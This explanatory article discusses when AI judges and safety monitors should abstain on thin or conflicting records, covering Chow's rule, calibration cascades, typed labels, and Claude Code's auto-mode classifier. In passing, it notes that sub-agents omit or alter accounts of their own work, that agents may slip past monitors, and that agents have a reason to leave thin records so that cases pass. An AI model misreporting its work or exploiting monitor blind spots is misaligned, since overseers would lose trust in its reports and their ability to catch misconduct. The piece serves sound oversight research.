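# Teaching AI judges and monitors to abstain when evidence is missing

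## Judges, monitors and the option to abstain

Developers use language models to check the work of other language models. A *judge* is a model that grades another model's output, either to measure its quality or to supply the reward during training. The judge bases its verdict on the *record*, which is all the material it is given (the answer, the reasoning, the tool calls, the logs, the retrieved documents). A *monitor* is a judge that reads the record of an AI system's behaviour and looks for misconduct or failure. Most judges return a verdict on every case, such as "correct" or "incorrect", or "allow" or "block". Some can also *abstain* by returning "cannot tell". This option matters because judges often have a *thin record*, which lacks the evidence needed for a sound verdict.

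A typical judging job uses AgentProcessBench, a collection of runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a search engine or a command line. The judge reads a run and decides whether one designated step was correct.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a real-time monitor. By default, the agent used to ask its user before running a command. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Before a potentially damaging command runs, a quick first pass decides whether to block it. If the first pass would block the command, a slower second pass reasons through the same input and makes the final decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports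 that in September OpenAI extended its own misalignment monitoring to all tool-using work in the external deployment of GPT-6 Astra.

### Why records are thin

Sometimes the developer deliberately limits the evidence a monitor receives. The Claude Code classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes tool results because they can contain hostile instructions. But if the agent moves to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier has no way to determine whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation, though it has since started giving the classifier the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

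More often the gaps are a by-product of how agents work. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps by hiding part of each agent run that a judge had ruled on correctly, then asking the same judge again. Across four benchmarks and seven models, the judges lost the correct verdict in 31.0% of cases when a single high-level action replaced several low-level operations, 30.9% when only the returned result of a sub-agent's work remained, and 20.3% when a marker replaced the earlier history. Putting the hidden material back recovered 85.5% of the losses, so missing evidence probably explains most of them. But the losses include cases where the judge gave no verdict, which may well be the right response to an incomplete record.

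Nobody writing a summary can foresee every detail that will matter later. An agent on a long task compresses its history into a summary once the history outgrows the model's context window, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the agent commits to this summary before the later question arrives. Each further round of compression works from the previous summary and can only lose more information. *KVMem* (2026) states formally that two different histories H₁ and H₂ can have the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂), because compression loses information. If H₁ contains a theft and H₂ does not, a monitor that reads only the summary cannot tell which history occurred, however capable it is.

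Sub-agents add a further problem because they may write the account of their own work. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), a lead agent asked its sub-agents to return a history of their own turns. The researchers read 24 of these runs, and every returned history omitted or altered something. One sub-agent kept resetting its history as it re-ran its work, and returned a version that covered only the last turn. A reader would conclude that the inbox had held nothing to process, and would see none of the four errors the sub-agent had hit.

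Logs can also be missing steps, and *AgentMark* (2026) lists incomplete logging, execution failures and deletion by the platform as causes. Even a complete log may lack the evidence a judge needs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which user request authorised the recipient. In fact-checking, a judge checks a claim against passages retrieved by a search, and the search may have missed the page that shows whether the claim is true.

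### Three reasons to withhold a verdict

A judge can have good grounds for answering "cannot tell" even when the record is complete, because the case may be hard. For example, a long proof may have every line present but contain a step that the judge can neither confirm nor refute. A stronger judge, or more time, might resolve this *uncertainty about a hard case*.

*Insufficient evidence*, by contrast, means the record lacks the information needed to settle the question either way, as in the job abc123 example. A more capable classifier reading the same input would be no better able to tell where the name came from.

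When evidence is *conflicting*, the record contains material support for both verdicts. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gives an example from the fact-checking benchmark AVeriTeC, the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence in the record refutes the claim for healthy people but adds a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. A panel of three judges could have answered "conflicting" but returned "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96. Xu argues that retrieving more evidence cannot fix such a case, because nothing was missing. That seems slightly too strong, since a later and better study can settle a dispute, but it is right about the existing record.

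A single confidence score hides these differences. A judge might put the probability of "correct" at 50% in all three situations, and that number would not be enough to decide whether to call a stronger model, fetch a document or report a dispute. The mask example is worse because the score was high and gave no warning. Judges can tell the labels apart to some degree. On AVeriTeC, the judges in Xu's study returned "conflicting" on 77% of the cases with that label and "insufficient" on 69% of the cases with that label. These rates depend on the benchmark's own labels, and nobody has established how reliable the "conflicting" label is.

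Recognizing or rewarding another model's abstention is also different from abstaining as a judge. The grader for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. "Not attempted" is a definite verdict that the answering model abstained. Similarly, a judge that rewards a model for saying "I don't know" need not be able to give that response itself. Much of the research on training concerns answering models that are rewarded in this way.

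Software around the judge can also produce verdicts that look like abstentions. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found that some "not enough information" verdicts came from a validation rule that had overridden the judge's decision. Across ten judges, such rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. In the final accuracy figures, this fault looked like excessive abstention by the judge.

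### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose a judge faces 1,000 cases, gives a verdict on 800 and gets 40 of those wrong. Its *coverage*, the share of cases on which it gives a verdict, is 80%. Its *selective risk*, the error rate among those verdicts, is 40/800, or 5%. If it had to decide every case and got 60 of the remaining 200 wrong, its error rate would be 100/1,000, or 10%. In this example, abstaining halves the error rate but leaves 200 cases undecided.

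Selective risk and coverage each mean little without the other. A judge that rules on one easy case in 1,000 and gets it right has a selective risk of zero but coverage of only 0.1%. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes accuracy and coverage as competing goals for this reason. If the 200 undecided cases go to a person who errs on 10% of them, that adds 20 errors to the judge's 40, for a combined error rate of 6% across all 1,000 cases. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that when someone else decides the remaining cases, the output of the whole system is what counts.

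Low coverage also doesn't show that a model abstains on the right questions. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, reproduces SimpleQA results for several models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 90.8% of the questions and got 53% of its attempts wrong. Claude 3 Sonnet attempted only 25% and still got 77% of those wrong. These models were answering questions, not judging answers, but coverage and error rates are calculated the same way for judges.

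### Chow's rule

The standard answer to how sure a judge should be before it gives a verdict comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can reject a smudged letter instead of guessing. Chow published the rule for when to do so in 1957 and an analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

Give the judge a reward of +1 for a right verdict, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where λ is the penalty for error. If the judge is right with probability *p*, a verdict earns on average

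*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−λ) = *p*(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining earns 0. The verdict is therefore the better choice when *p*(1 + λ) > λ, that is, when

*p* > λ/(1 + λ).

This is *Chow's threshold*. With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the judge should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. The threshold rises to 75% with λ = 3 and 90% with λ = 9. With λ = 0 the threshold is zero, so a judge that isn't penalized for errors should always guess.

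Many papers write the same rule in terms of losses. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) assigns a loss of 1 to an error and *c* to an abstention, so the judge answers when *p* exceeds 1 − *c*. The two forms agree if *c* = 1/(1 + λ). *ATRO* also requires *c* to be below one half when there are only two possible verdicts. The more likely verdict is right at least half the time, so its expected loss is at most one half, and an abstention with a larger loss would never be worthwhile.

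The choice of λ can change how models rank. When Ravikumar rescored the SimpleQA results with λ = 1, o1-preview came first of eight models. With λ = 2, it fell to fifth and Claude 3 Sonnet came first. A hypothetical model that never answers beat all eight both times, because the best accuracy on attempted questions was 47%, below even the 50% threshold for λ = 1.

Chow's rule takes *p* as known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that the requirement is a bit weaker. A judge with a threshold of 80% only needs to determine whether *p* is above or below 80%, and it should answer whether *p* is 88% or 96%. But if a judge states 90% and is right 60% of the time, the rule will have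 it answer when it should abstain. Such a judge lacks *calibration*, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

### The monitor's version

A monitor can miss misconduct or raise a false alarm, and the two errors are rarely equally harmful. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a missed case, 10 to a false alarm, and 1 to abstaining, which sends the case to a reviewer. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If *q* is the probability of misconduct given the record, the expected loss is 100*q* for passing the case, 10(1 − *q*) for flagging it, and 1 for abstaining.

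Passing is better than abstaining when 100*q* < 1, which means *q* is below 1%. Flagging is better than abstaining when 10(1 − *q*) < 1, which means *q* is above 90%. Between 1% and 90%, the monitor should abstain.

| Probability of misconduct | Cost of passing | Cost of flagging | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 9.95 | 1 |
| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| 95% | 95 | 0.5 | 1 |

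The abstention band is very wide and lopsided. A monitor that assigns a 95% probability to an agent having behaved well should still send the case for review, because a 5% chance of a miss carries five times the expected loss of a review. Without a reviewer, the monitor would switch from passing to flagging where 100*q* = 10(1 − *q*), at about 9%. At that point either verdict has an expected loss of about 9.1, so abstaining is never worthwhile if the loss from a review exceeds 9.1.

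### What happens to an abstained case

The calculation assumes that abstained cases are *escalated*, meaning that a stronger model or a person takes over. A running system could instead pass or block them. If it passes every abstained case, "cannot tell" has an expected loss of 100*q*, the same as a pass. If it blocks every abstained case, the expected loss is 10(1 − *q*), the same as a flag. Abstention is therefore a separate action with its own expected loss only when cases are escalated. Passing abstained cases also gives an agent that benefits from a pass a reason to leave a thin record.

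Claude Code uses more than one of these routes. Its classifier has no "cannot tell" output. Instead, Anthropic instructs the first pass to err on the side of blocking and sends whatever it flags to a second pass. On 10,000 real tool calls, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second pass cut that to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, adding the second pass raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The sample is small, but the rise suggests that escalation can lose true alarms along with false ones. After a block, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code brings in the user. If no user is present, the process terminates.

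*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) treats abstention as handing the case to an expert, who may also be wrong. When all errors are penalized equally, the model hands over the case whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. Chow's rule, which sets a fixed penalty for abstaining, is a special case.

Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of real misconduct and raises no false alarms. The expected loss from a review is then 1 + 10*q*. The monitor's lower threshold rises only from 1% to 1.1%, but the upper one falls from 90% to 45%, because above 45% flagging a case directly has a lower expected loss than sending it to a reviewer who might miss the misconduct.

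Real reviewers can be much worse than that. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. With reviewers like these, the band for abstaining shrinks to between roughly 7% and 9%, which is too narrow to be of much use. This is probably too pessimistic for escalation in general, because these testers were clicking through long runs of routine prompts, and someone who sees only the doubtful cases may look more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

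A reviewer's access to information may matter as much as the reviewer's care. Mozannar and Sontag allow for an expert who has information that the model lacks. When the record is thin, the reason to escalate is to reach a reviewer with the missing information. A stronger model that reads the same summary may do better on a hard case, but it cannot recover what the summary left out.

Researchers and developers have taken three views of what a judge should do when evidence is missing. The first is that it should abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold based on how harmful errors would be, ideally with a statistical guarantee on selective risk. The second is that it should abstain when the evidence in the record cannot support a verdict, however confident it is. The third is that it should try to get the missing evidence and fail the case if it cannot.

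## The view that a judge should abstain when its confidence is low

In the best version of this view, a developer runs the judge on a *calibration set*, a sample of cases with known answers, counts the errors above each level of confidence, and sets the threshold from those counts. This method doesn't need the exact probabilities that Chow's rule assumes. A score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of being right, as long as higher scores usually go with fewer errors.

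The method works with any judge that can give a confidence score for each case. The user chooses an acceptable error rate in advance, and the error rate among the judge's verdicts provably stays at or below that level. If the confidence scores are poor, the judge abstains more often, but the bound still holds.

### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) is the starting point for language model judges. Its judges compare two answers and try to pick the one people would prefer, so a verdict is "correct" if it matches the majority of human annotators.

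The probability that a judge assigns to its chosen answer is the obvious measure of its confidence, but it can be a poor guide to accuracy. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 72% of pairs, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 21.7 percentage points, mostly because it was overconfident. The confidence that the model stated when asked was about as inaccurate.

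Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge five times, each time with five example judgments from a different human annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. Confidence falls if the five simulated annotators disagree. This cut the average gap to 9.5 points. The same procedure with random labels on the examples cut the gap to 11.3 points, so most of the gain on AlpacaEval probably comes from averaging over varied prompts, and imitating real people probably adds a little.

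The next step is to choose the threshold, using *fixed-sequence testing* on 500 labelled pairs. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts the judge's verdicts and errors above it. If there are *k* errors in *n* verdicts, the upper bound on the true error rate is the largest *R* for which

P(Bin(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ δ.

Here Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of errors in *n* independent verdicts when the true error rate is *R*, and δ is the accepted chance that an unlucky sample makes the bound too low. If the upper bound is at or below the target, the procedure loosens the threshold and tests again. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

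Suppose we have 500 labelled cases, a target error rate of 10% and δ = 10%. The counts might look like this:

| Threshold | Verdicts | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 260 | 22 | 8.5% | 11.1% | Fail |

The threshold is 0.90 and coverage is 200/500, or 40%. At 0.85 the observed error rate is still below 10%, but a judge with a true error rate of 11% would do at least this well slightly more than one time in ten.

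The fixed order matters because if we tried many thresholds and kept the one with the best coverage, a bad threshold might pass by luck. With a fixed order, the procedure can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

### Passing cases to stronger judges

Jung and colleagues also arrange judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, evaluates each case first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

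The cases that reach a later judge are harder than average, so the researchers set each judge's threshold using only the calibration cases on which the earlier judges abstained. They choose each threshold so that the probability of that judge's error rate exceeding the target is at most δ/3. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it can exceed the target only if at least one of theirs does. The probability of that is at most δ/3 + δ/3 + δ/3 = δ.

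Jung and colleagues ran the cascade on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with δ = 10%. For comparison, they treated GPT-4-turbo's confidence as accurate, for example by using a threshold of 0.90 for a 90% target.

| Dataset and target agreement | Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries, 90% | GPT-4-turbo at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| TL;DR summaries, 90% | Cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |
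| Chatbot Arena, 85% | GPT-4-turbo at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | Cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J, 80% | GPT-4-turbo at face value | 72.0% | 2.4% |
| Auto-J, 80% | Cascade | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The cascade met its proven guarantee, but it left between 37% and 57% of cases undecided. Setting the threshold from the observed error rate, without the upper bound, gave GPT-4-turbo 57.7% coverage on TL;DR and met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

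The cascade can also save money, because GPT-4-turbo gave only 17.5% of its verdicts on Chatbot Arena. But prompting each judge five times made the cascade 2.8 times as expensive as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With one prompt per judge, the cost fell to 66% of that baseline and coverage dropped only slightly, to 60.9%.

The abstentions seem sensible, since human annotators agreed with one another 81.5% of the time on pairs where the cascade abstained and 90.2% on the pairs it judged. This shows that the judges' confidence tends to be low where people disagree about which answer is better. The experiment provides little evidence about cases where information is missing, because the judges saw the question and both answers in full.

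### Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain

Missing evidence matters more in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), where judges must decide whether an answer to a factual question is true without a reference answer, and may lack the knowledge to do so. *SCOPE* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, extended selective judging of answer pairs. It combines the judge's preferences from both orders of the two answers so that a bias toward one position doesn't distort the judge's confidence.

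The new method measures uncertainty by *entropy*. If *p* is the probability that the judge assigns to "True", the entropy is

−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

The entropy is highest when *p* is 50% and falls to zero as the judge becomes certain of either verdict. The judge first answers from its own knowledge, and the system accepts the verdict if the entropy is below a threshold *t*₁. Otherwise the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. It accepts the new verdict if the entropy is below a second threshold, *t*₂, and abstains if not. The researchers intend abstained cases for human review, though no reviewers took part in the experiments.

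They tested four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters on answers from two models, using 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and δ = 5%. In all 32 combinations, the average error rate over 100 random splits was at or below the target. Retrieval often raised coverage enormously. These figures are for answers by Qwen3-8B and a target error rate of 20%:

| Judge | Benchmark | Coverage without retrieval | Coverage with retrieval |
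|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Open | 7% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 40% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | PopQA | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 87% | 100% |

An error rate of 20% is high for a judge. With a target of 5%, coverage was at most 21% on any benchmark and at most 1% on NQ-Open. Qwen3-4B with retrieval reached full coverage on PopQA at the 20% target, but it got 16% of all cases wrong and so met the target without abstaining.

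On HotpotQA, most of the gain may come from the change of prompt rather than the retrieved evidence. For Qwen3-8B, retrieval raised coverage from 5% to 74% at the 20% target, but when Badshah and colleagues used the retrieval prompt with no search results in it, coverage was still 57%. They write in their discussion that coverage was 7% or less in all the controls without retrieval, which doesn't match their table.

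The retrieval prompt also tells the judge to use its best judgment if the search results are inconclusive. The judge cannot report that the evidence is insufficient, so the system abstains only if the judge's probabilities for "True" and "False" are close. Entropy does reflect some problems with the evidence. It rose after retrieval in 14–29% of cases, most often on the two benchmarks where the search results tended to be only partly relevant or to contradict each other.

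### What the guarantee covers

The proof in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. In its main experiments, however, the paper searches all the pairs for the one with the highest coverage, so a pair can pass by chance more often than δ allows. The paper also tests a correction that divides δ by the number of pairs. For Qwen3-8B at the 20% target, this cut coverage from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, but only from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA.

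This correction is too strict because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases. The researchers expect a better correction to give coverage close to the original figures. That is plausible, and error rates did stay within the target in testing, but the proof doesn't apply to the highest coverage figures.

The guarantee also depends on the labels in the calibration set, because the bound limits disagreement with those labels, whether or not they are correct. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced the labels by comparing each answer with reference answers. When the researchers used exact text matching instead, Qwen3-14B's coverage on NQ-Open fell from 56% to zero at a target of 15%, because the new labels counted many correct answers as wrong.

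Finally, the calibration cases and the future cases must be independent draws from the same population. The results can hold despite small departures from this. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches about three months later, when many of the top pages had changed, and the old thresholds still kept errors within the target on both benchmarks. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from others. The cascade met its target of 85% agreement in 91.0% of runs, though coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. But neither test introduced a new kind of task, and Badshah and colleagues say that changing the task, the judge or the model under evaluation requires recalibrating.

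### Confidence in content moderation

Content moderation is a useful test because platforms already send doubtful posts to human reviewers. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, let a moderating model answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". "Inconclusive evidence" is for problems such as a missing transcript or an ambiguous video frame, and "inconclusive definition" is for cases the platform's policy doesn't settle.

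A simple linear model then combines these answers with the moderator's token probabilities and stated confidence to predict how likely the moderator is to be right. Cases with a low score go to a person. The platform still gets a single number, but it also gets a reason for the doubt, so it can send evidence problems to senior reviewers and policy gaps to the people who write the rules.

With GPT-4o-mini on a text dataset, the learned predictor escalated 148 of about 900 cases, compared with 331 for the best single confidence score. Bachar and colleagues report that the predictor cut costs by 71%, from $132 to $38. But their formula adds a charge for each missed error and subtracts the same amount for each caught one, so it counts every caught error twice. If we count each error once, their published accuracy figures imply a saving of about 43% over the single score. The predictor would then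 cost only about 7% less than never escalating, using their assumption that a review costs 64% as much as an error.

Results on a video dataset were mixed, with no saving for some models. Removing the two "inconclusive" answers from the predictor raised costs, most clearly for two Gemini models, so these answers carry some information. The experiments measured how the answers affected costs, which doesn't establish that evidence was really missing when the moderator reported that it was.

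*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident. A standard remedy is *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of each verdict by a constant. A constant of 3, for example, turns 99% confidence into 82%. The best constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

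Temperature scaling makes Chow's threshold more usable, but if the threshold is set on labelled data, the judge abstains on the same cases with or without scaling, because scaling keeps the cases in the same order of confidence. How much abstaining helps depends on whether the errors are among the least confident cases, and this varied a lot. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the cases, the error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from about 32% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Yet the two models had almost identical calibration errors before scaling.

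The four specialized moderation models that Hu tested had fewer false alarms and better calibration on average than the general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

### An average can hide a bad group

The bound limits the average error rate across all verdicts. In the worked example, 8 of the 200 verdicts above the 0.90 threshold could have concerned thin records. If the judge got 4 of those 8 wrong, it did no better than a coin toss on thin records. The other 192 verdicts would then contain 8 errors, so the overall error rate would still be 6% and the threshold would still pass.

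This can happen even if future cases match the calibration set. If the mix of cases changes, the bound itself can fail. Even if each group's error rate stays the same, the overall error rate reaches 10% when thin records make up about 13% of verdicts, and 18% when they make up 30%.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in models that answer multiple-choice questions. The researchers set a single threshold for a 10% error rate and then changed the mix of easy and hard questions. The error rate exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials.

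*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test to a thin record. It studied models that choose from a fixed list of options, and removed the correct option from some lists, so the model should always have abstained on those. The full system still answered about 60% of them. The models were small (0.6 and 4 billion parameters), and larger ones may do better. But confidence here mostly reflects how clearly one option beats the others, and an option can win easily even when all of them are wrong. A judge's confidence can also be above the threshold when the evidence conflicts, as the mask example showed.

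An average error rate can also hide a monitor's failure to catch misconduct. If 1% of agent runs contain misconduct, a monitor that passes every run is wrong only 1% of the time. It meets a 5% error target without ever abstaining, even though it misses every case of misconduct.

A developer can fix this by setting a separate bound on missed misconduct, but that requires many labelled examples. A monitor would have to rule on 230 known cases of misconduct without missing any to show, with 90% confidence (δ = 10%), that it misses at most 1% of the misconduct it rules on. A perfect score on the 52 real cases in Anthropic's test of auto mode would support a weaker bound of 4.3%.

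### Separate thresholds and recalibration

Defenders of the confidence view can reply that a developer should set a separate threshold for each type of case. Salem and colleagues set separate thresholds for questions of different difficulty. For Qwen3-4B on a set of science questions, the error rate had exceeded the 10% target in 11% of trials, and with separate thresholds it exceeded the target in none of 500. The share of questions answered also fell, from 84.9% to 47.8%. The error rate among the remaining answers was only 1.8%, so the method abstained much more than the target required.

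Separate thresholds don't always reduce coverage. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) analyses a case in which confidence doesn't predict errors within each group but the groups have different error rates. With separate thresholds, the judge can give verdicts on all cases in a group whose error rate is below the target and must abstain on all cases in a group above it. A single threshold would make the judge abstain on some cases in the lower-error group to offset errors in the other.

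Rare groups remain a problem. Salem and colleagues don't set a separate threshold for any group with fewer than 30 calibration cases, because even a perfect record on so few cases can't support a 10% bound at their confidence level. These cases use a broader group's threshold instead, which again limits only an average across that group. An unusual kind of agent failure would probably be handled this way.

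Another reply is to plan for changes in the mix of case types. *CS-WCP* (2026) develops a method for judges whose future mix is uncertain. The method returns a set of possible verdicts and treats a large set as an abstention. *CS-WCP* warns in its ethics statement that the method's guarantee doesn't establish that the judge is accurate or unbiased.

Recalibration can help after a change. Saeed and colleagues built a system that monitors inputs and verdicts for shifts, switches to a stricter threshold after an alarm, and sets a new threshold once labelled cases arrive. One of its tests detected 95–99% of changes in how often each answer was correct. Using a confidence score trained to predict errors also helped. With this score, the 10% target was exceeded in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on shifted data, compared with 5 to 15 with the model's highest option probability. But Saeed and colleagues accept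 that no guarantee is possible for a shift the system hasn't seen, and somebody has to label cases from the new situation before recalibration can start.

Both replies are harder to apply to thin records. A separate threshold for thin records requires software that can recognize them, and a system that had it could escalate those cases without using the judge's confidence. A more promising option is to add thin records to the calibration set. A developer could take complete records with known answers and hide parts of them, as Sheshanarayana and Goli did in their experiments on agent runs. The bound would then cover thin records too, if the hidden parts resemble the real gaps and occur about as often.

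The judge would still assign the same confidence to two histories with the same summary, so at any threshold it would either judge both or abstain on both. Calibration data can at best show how often histories with that summary contain misconduct that the summary omits, and whether that is often enough to justify abstaining on all such histories.

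## The view that a judge should abstain when the evidence cannot support a verdict

On the second view, a judge should give a verdict only when the content of the record supports it. Confidence is the wrong test because it measures only how strongly the judge favours one verdict over the others. Suppose a monitor is 97% confident that an agent was entitled to delete job abc123, because agents usually delete only their own jobs. If nothing in the record shows who created the job, the 97% is a base rate estimate that uses no evidence about who owned this job. That estimate may be good enough for ranking cases by risk, but it is a poor reason to report that the deletion was authorized.

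Abstaining when evidence is missing also avoids a weakness of confidence thresholds, which need recalibration when the mix of cases changes. Whether a record shows who created job abc123 doesn't depend on the other cases the monitor reviews. If the monitor names the missing fact when it abstains, the developer knows what to look for.

AI judges often treat a gap in the record as evidence that nothing happened. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this by having judges spot answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, and in some runs also a line from an index of replacements. For 24 of the replacements, the researchers deleted the index entry, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

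| Judge | Caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete index (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges passed most of the missed answers without comment. Changing the line to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't help. But when the researchers warned the judges that the index was incomplete, or presented the line as an unverified note, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught most of the answers they had missed (the result for Claude is less certain). The false alarms also returned, mostly about standards that a later document had updated but not replaced. These judges could allow for gaps in the index when they knew about them, but they rarely questioned the index on their own.

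### Typed labels and sufficiency checks

The simplest way to apply this view is to give the judge *typed labels*, which add separate options for insufficient evidence and conflicting evidence to the two ordinary verdicts. When the judge abstains, it then also reports why.

Another way is to check whether the evidence is sufficient before asking for a verdict. For models that answer questions, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient if it contains enough information to definitively support some plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The check doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a developer can run it on live cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of sufficiency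 matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. However, the definition doesn't require the text to be true, so a forged document can be sufficient.

*MiniVer-V* (2026) verifies claims about short videos by adding pieces of evidence until they pass a sufficiency threshold. If the system runs out of evidence first, it returns "insufficient", so the model itself never has to choose to abstain. In the accompanying benchmark, "insufficient" is the correct label for 59 of 195 claims.

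*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to score how sufficient the evidence is, from 0 to 1. Decisive evidence against a claim scores as high as decisive evidence for it, which keeps the sufficiency score separate from the verdict. But a middling score can mean either weak or conflicting evidence, and a single number can't distinguish the two, which is also a problem with confidence scores.

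### Cherry-pick Override

Xu tested whether judges use typed labels when they have them. The judges could answer "supports", "refutes", "insufficient" or "conflicting" on 285 claims from the AVeriTeC benchmark. The benchmark's label was "conflicting" for 150 of these, "insufficient" for 35, and "supported" or "refuted" for the other 100 (the clear claims). Every judge read the evidence that the benchmark's annotators had collected, so a poor search couldn't have hidden one side of a dispute.

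Xu uses the name *Cherry-pick Override* for cases where the evidence points both ways and the judge still answers "supports" or "refutes". The panel that refuted the face-mask claim with a confidence of 0.96 did this on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims. Four newer judges, tested individually, did it more often:

| Judge | Chose a direction on conflicting claims | Chose a direction on insufficient claims |
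|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | 17.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |

Xu describes the two rates as comparable for every judge. That is fair for the panel and Mistral, but GPT-5.6 Terra chose a direction less than a third as often when evidence was missing as when it conflicted. The rates for missing evidence are imprecise because they come from only 35 claims. On a second dataset, which pairs supporting and refuting sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles, three of the four judges did worse on claims with insufficient evidence than on those with conflicting evidence, and GPT-5.6 Terra did equally badly on both. So the problem probably isn't specific to conflicting evidence.

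These rates come from a prompt that strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label. It listed four situations that call for the label, told the judge not to reduce them to "refutes", and gave three worked examples. When Xu replaced this with a short definition of each label, the four judges chose a direction on 59–64% of the conflicting claims. They also applied "conflicting" to fewer of the clear claims, so the longer prompt wasn't simply making them use the label everywhere.

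The panel was almost as confident in the overrides as in its correct verdicts about clear claims, averaging 0.90 and 0.93 respectively. Poor calibration doesn't explain this, because on the clear claims the panel's confidence differed from its accuracy by only about 7 percentage points on average. The face-mask verdict would have passed every threshold Xu tested.

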